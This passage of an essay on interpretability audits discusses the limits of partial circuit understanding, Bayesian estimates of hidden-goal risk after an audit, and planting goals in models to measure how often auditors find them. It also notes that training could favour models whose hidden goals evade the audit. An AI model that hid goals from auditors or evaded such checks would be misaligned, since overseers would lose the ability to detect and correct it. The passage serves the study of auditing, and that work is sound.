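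A commenter on Gao's post argues more generally that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable because nobody can hold that much detail in mind. If people settle for strong but imperfect arguments instead, their approach differs from the pragmatic programme only in degree.

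One could also try to establish a limit on what the unexplained part can do without explaining it. The splice tests on SAEs do something similar, but they average over ordinary text and would miss a harmful mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million. A useful limit would have to hold for the worst input, and the methods that can prove such limits have so far worked only on small networks.

Partial circuits can't provide assurance that something is absent from a model, but researchers can discover what is there without a complete account of how the model works. The Sonnet researchers could show that a reassuring test result was wrong while understanding very little of the model. Partial methods can therefore give good reasons not to release a model, even if they can't prove that releasing it is safe.

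A search that finds nothing is also some evidence that nothing is there, and the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 60% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If the audit would find such a goal 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

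Researchers could estimate that success rate by planting goals in models and asking auditors to find them. If the auditors found 20 out of 20, the rate for goals of that kind would be at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The estimate wouldn't cover goals unlike the planted ones, so the problem of mechanisms nobody thought of would remain. It could also become outdated if developers used the audit's results in training, since training might then favour models whose goals the audit can't detect. Another commenter on Gao's post expects this to limit every pragmatic method, and hopes that deeper understanding would be harder to evade.

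Robert Wiblin's notes for a 2025 interview with Nanda suggest that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they combine interpretability with other methods. If a tool misses a concept one time in ten at random, three independent checks will all miss it only once in a thousand times. But if the tool can't represent the concept, more checks with the same tool won't help. Other methods add the most when they fail on different concepts from the tool. Rare concepts are a particular concern because SAEs are least likely to have latents for them.
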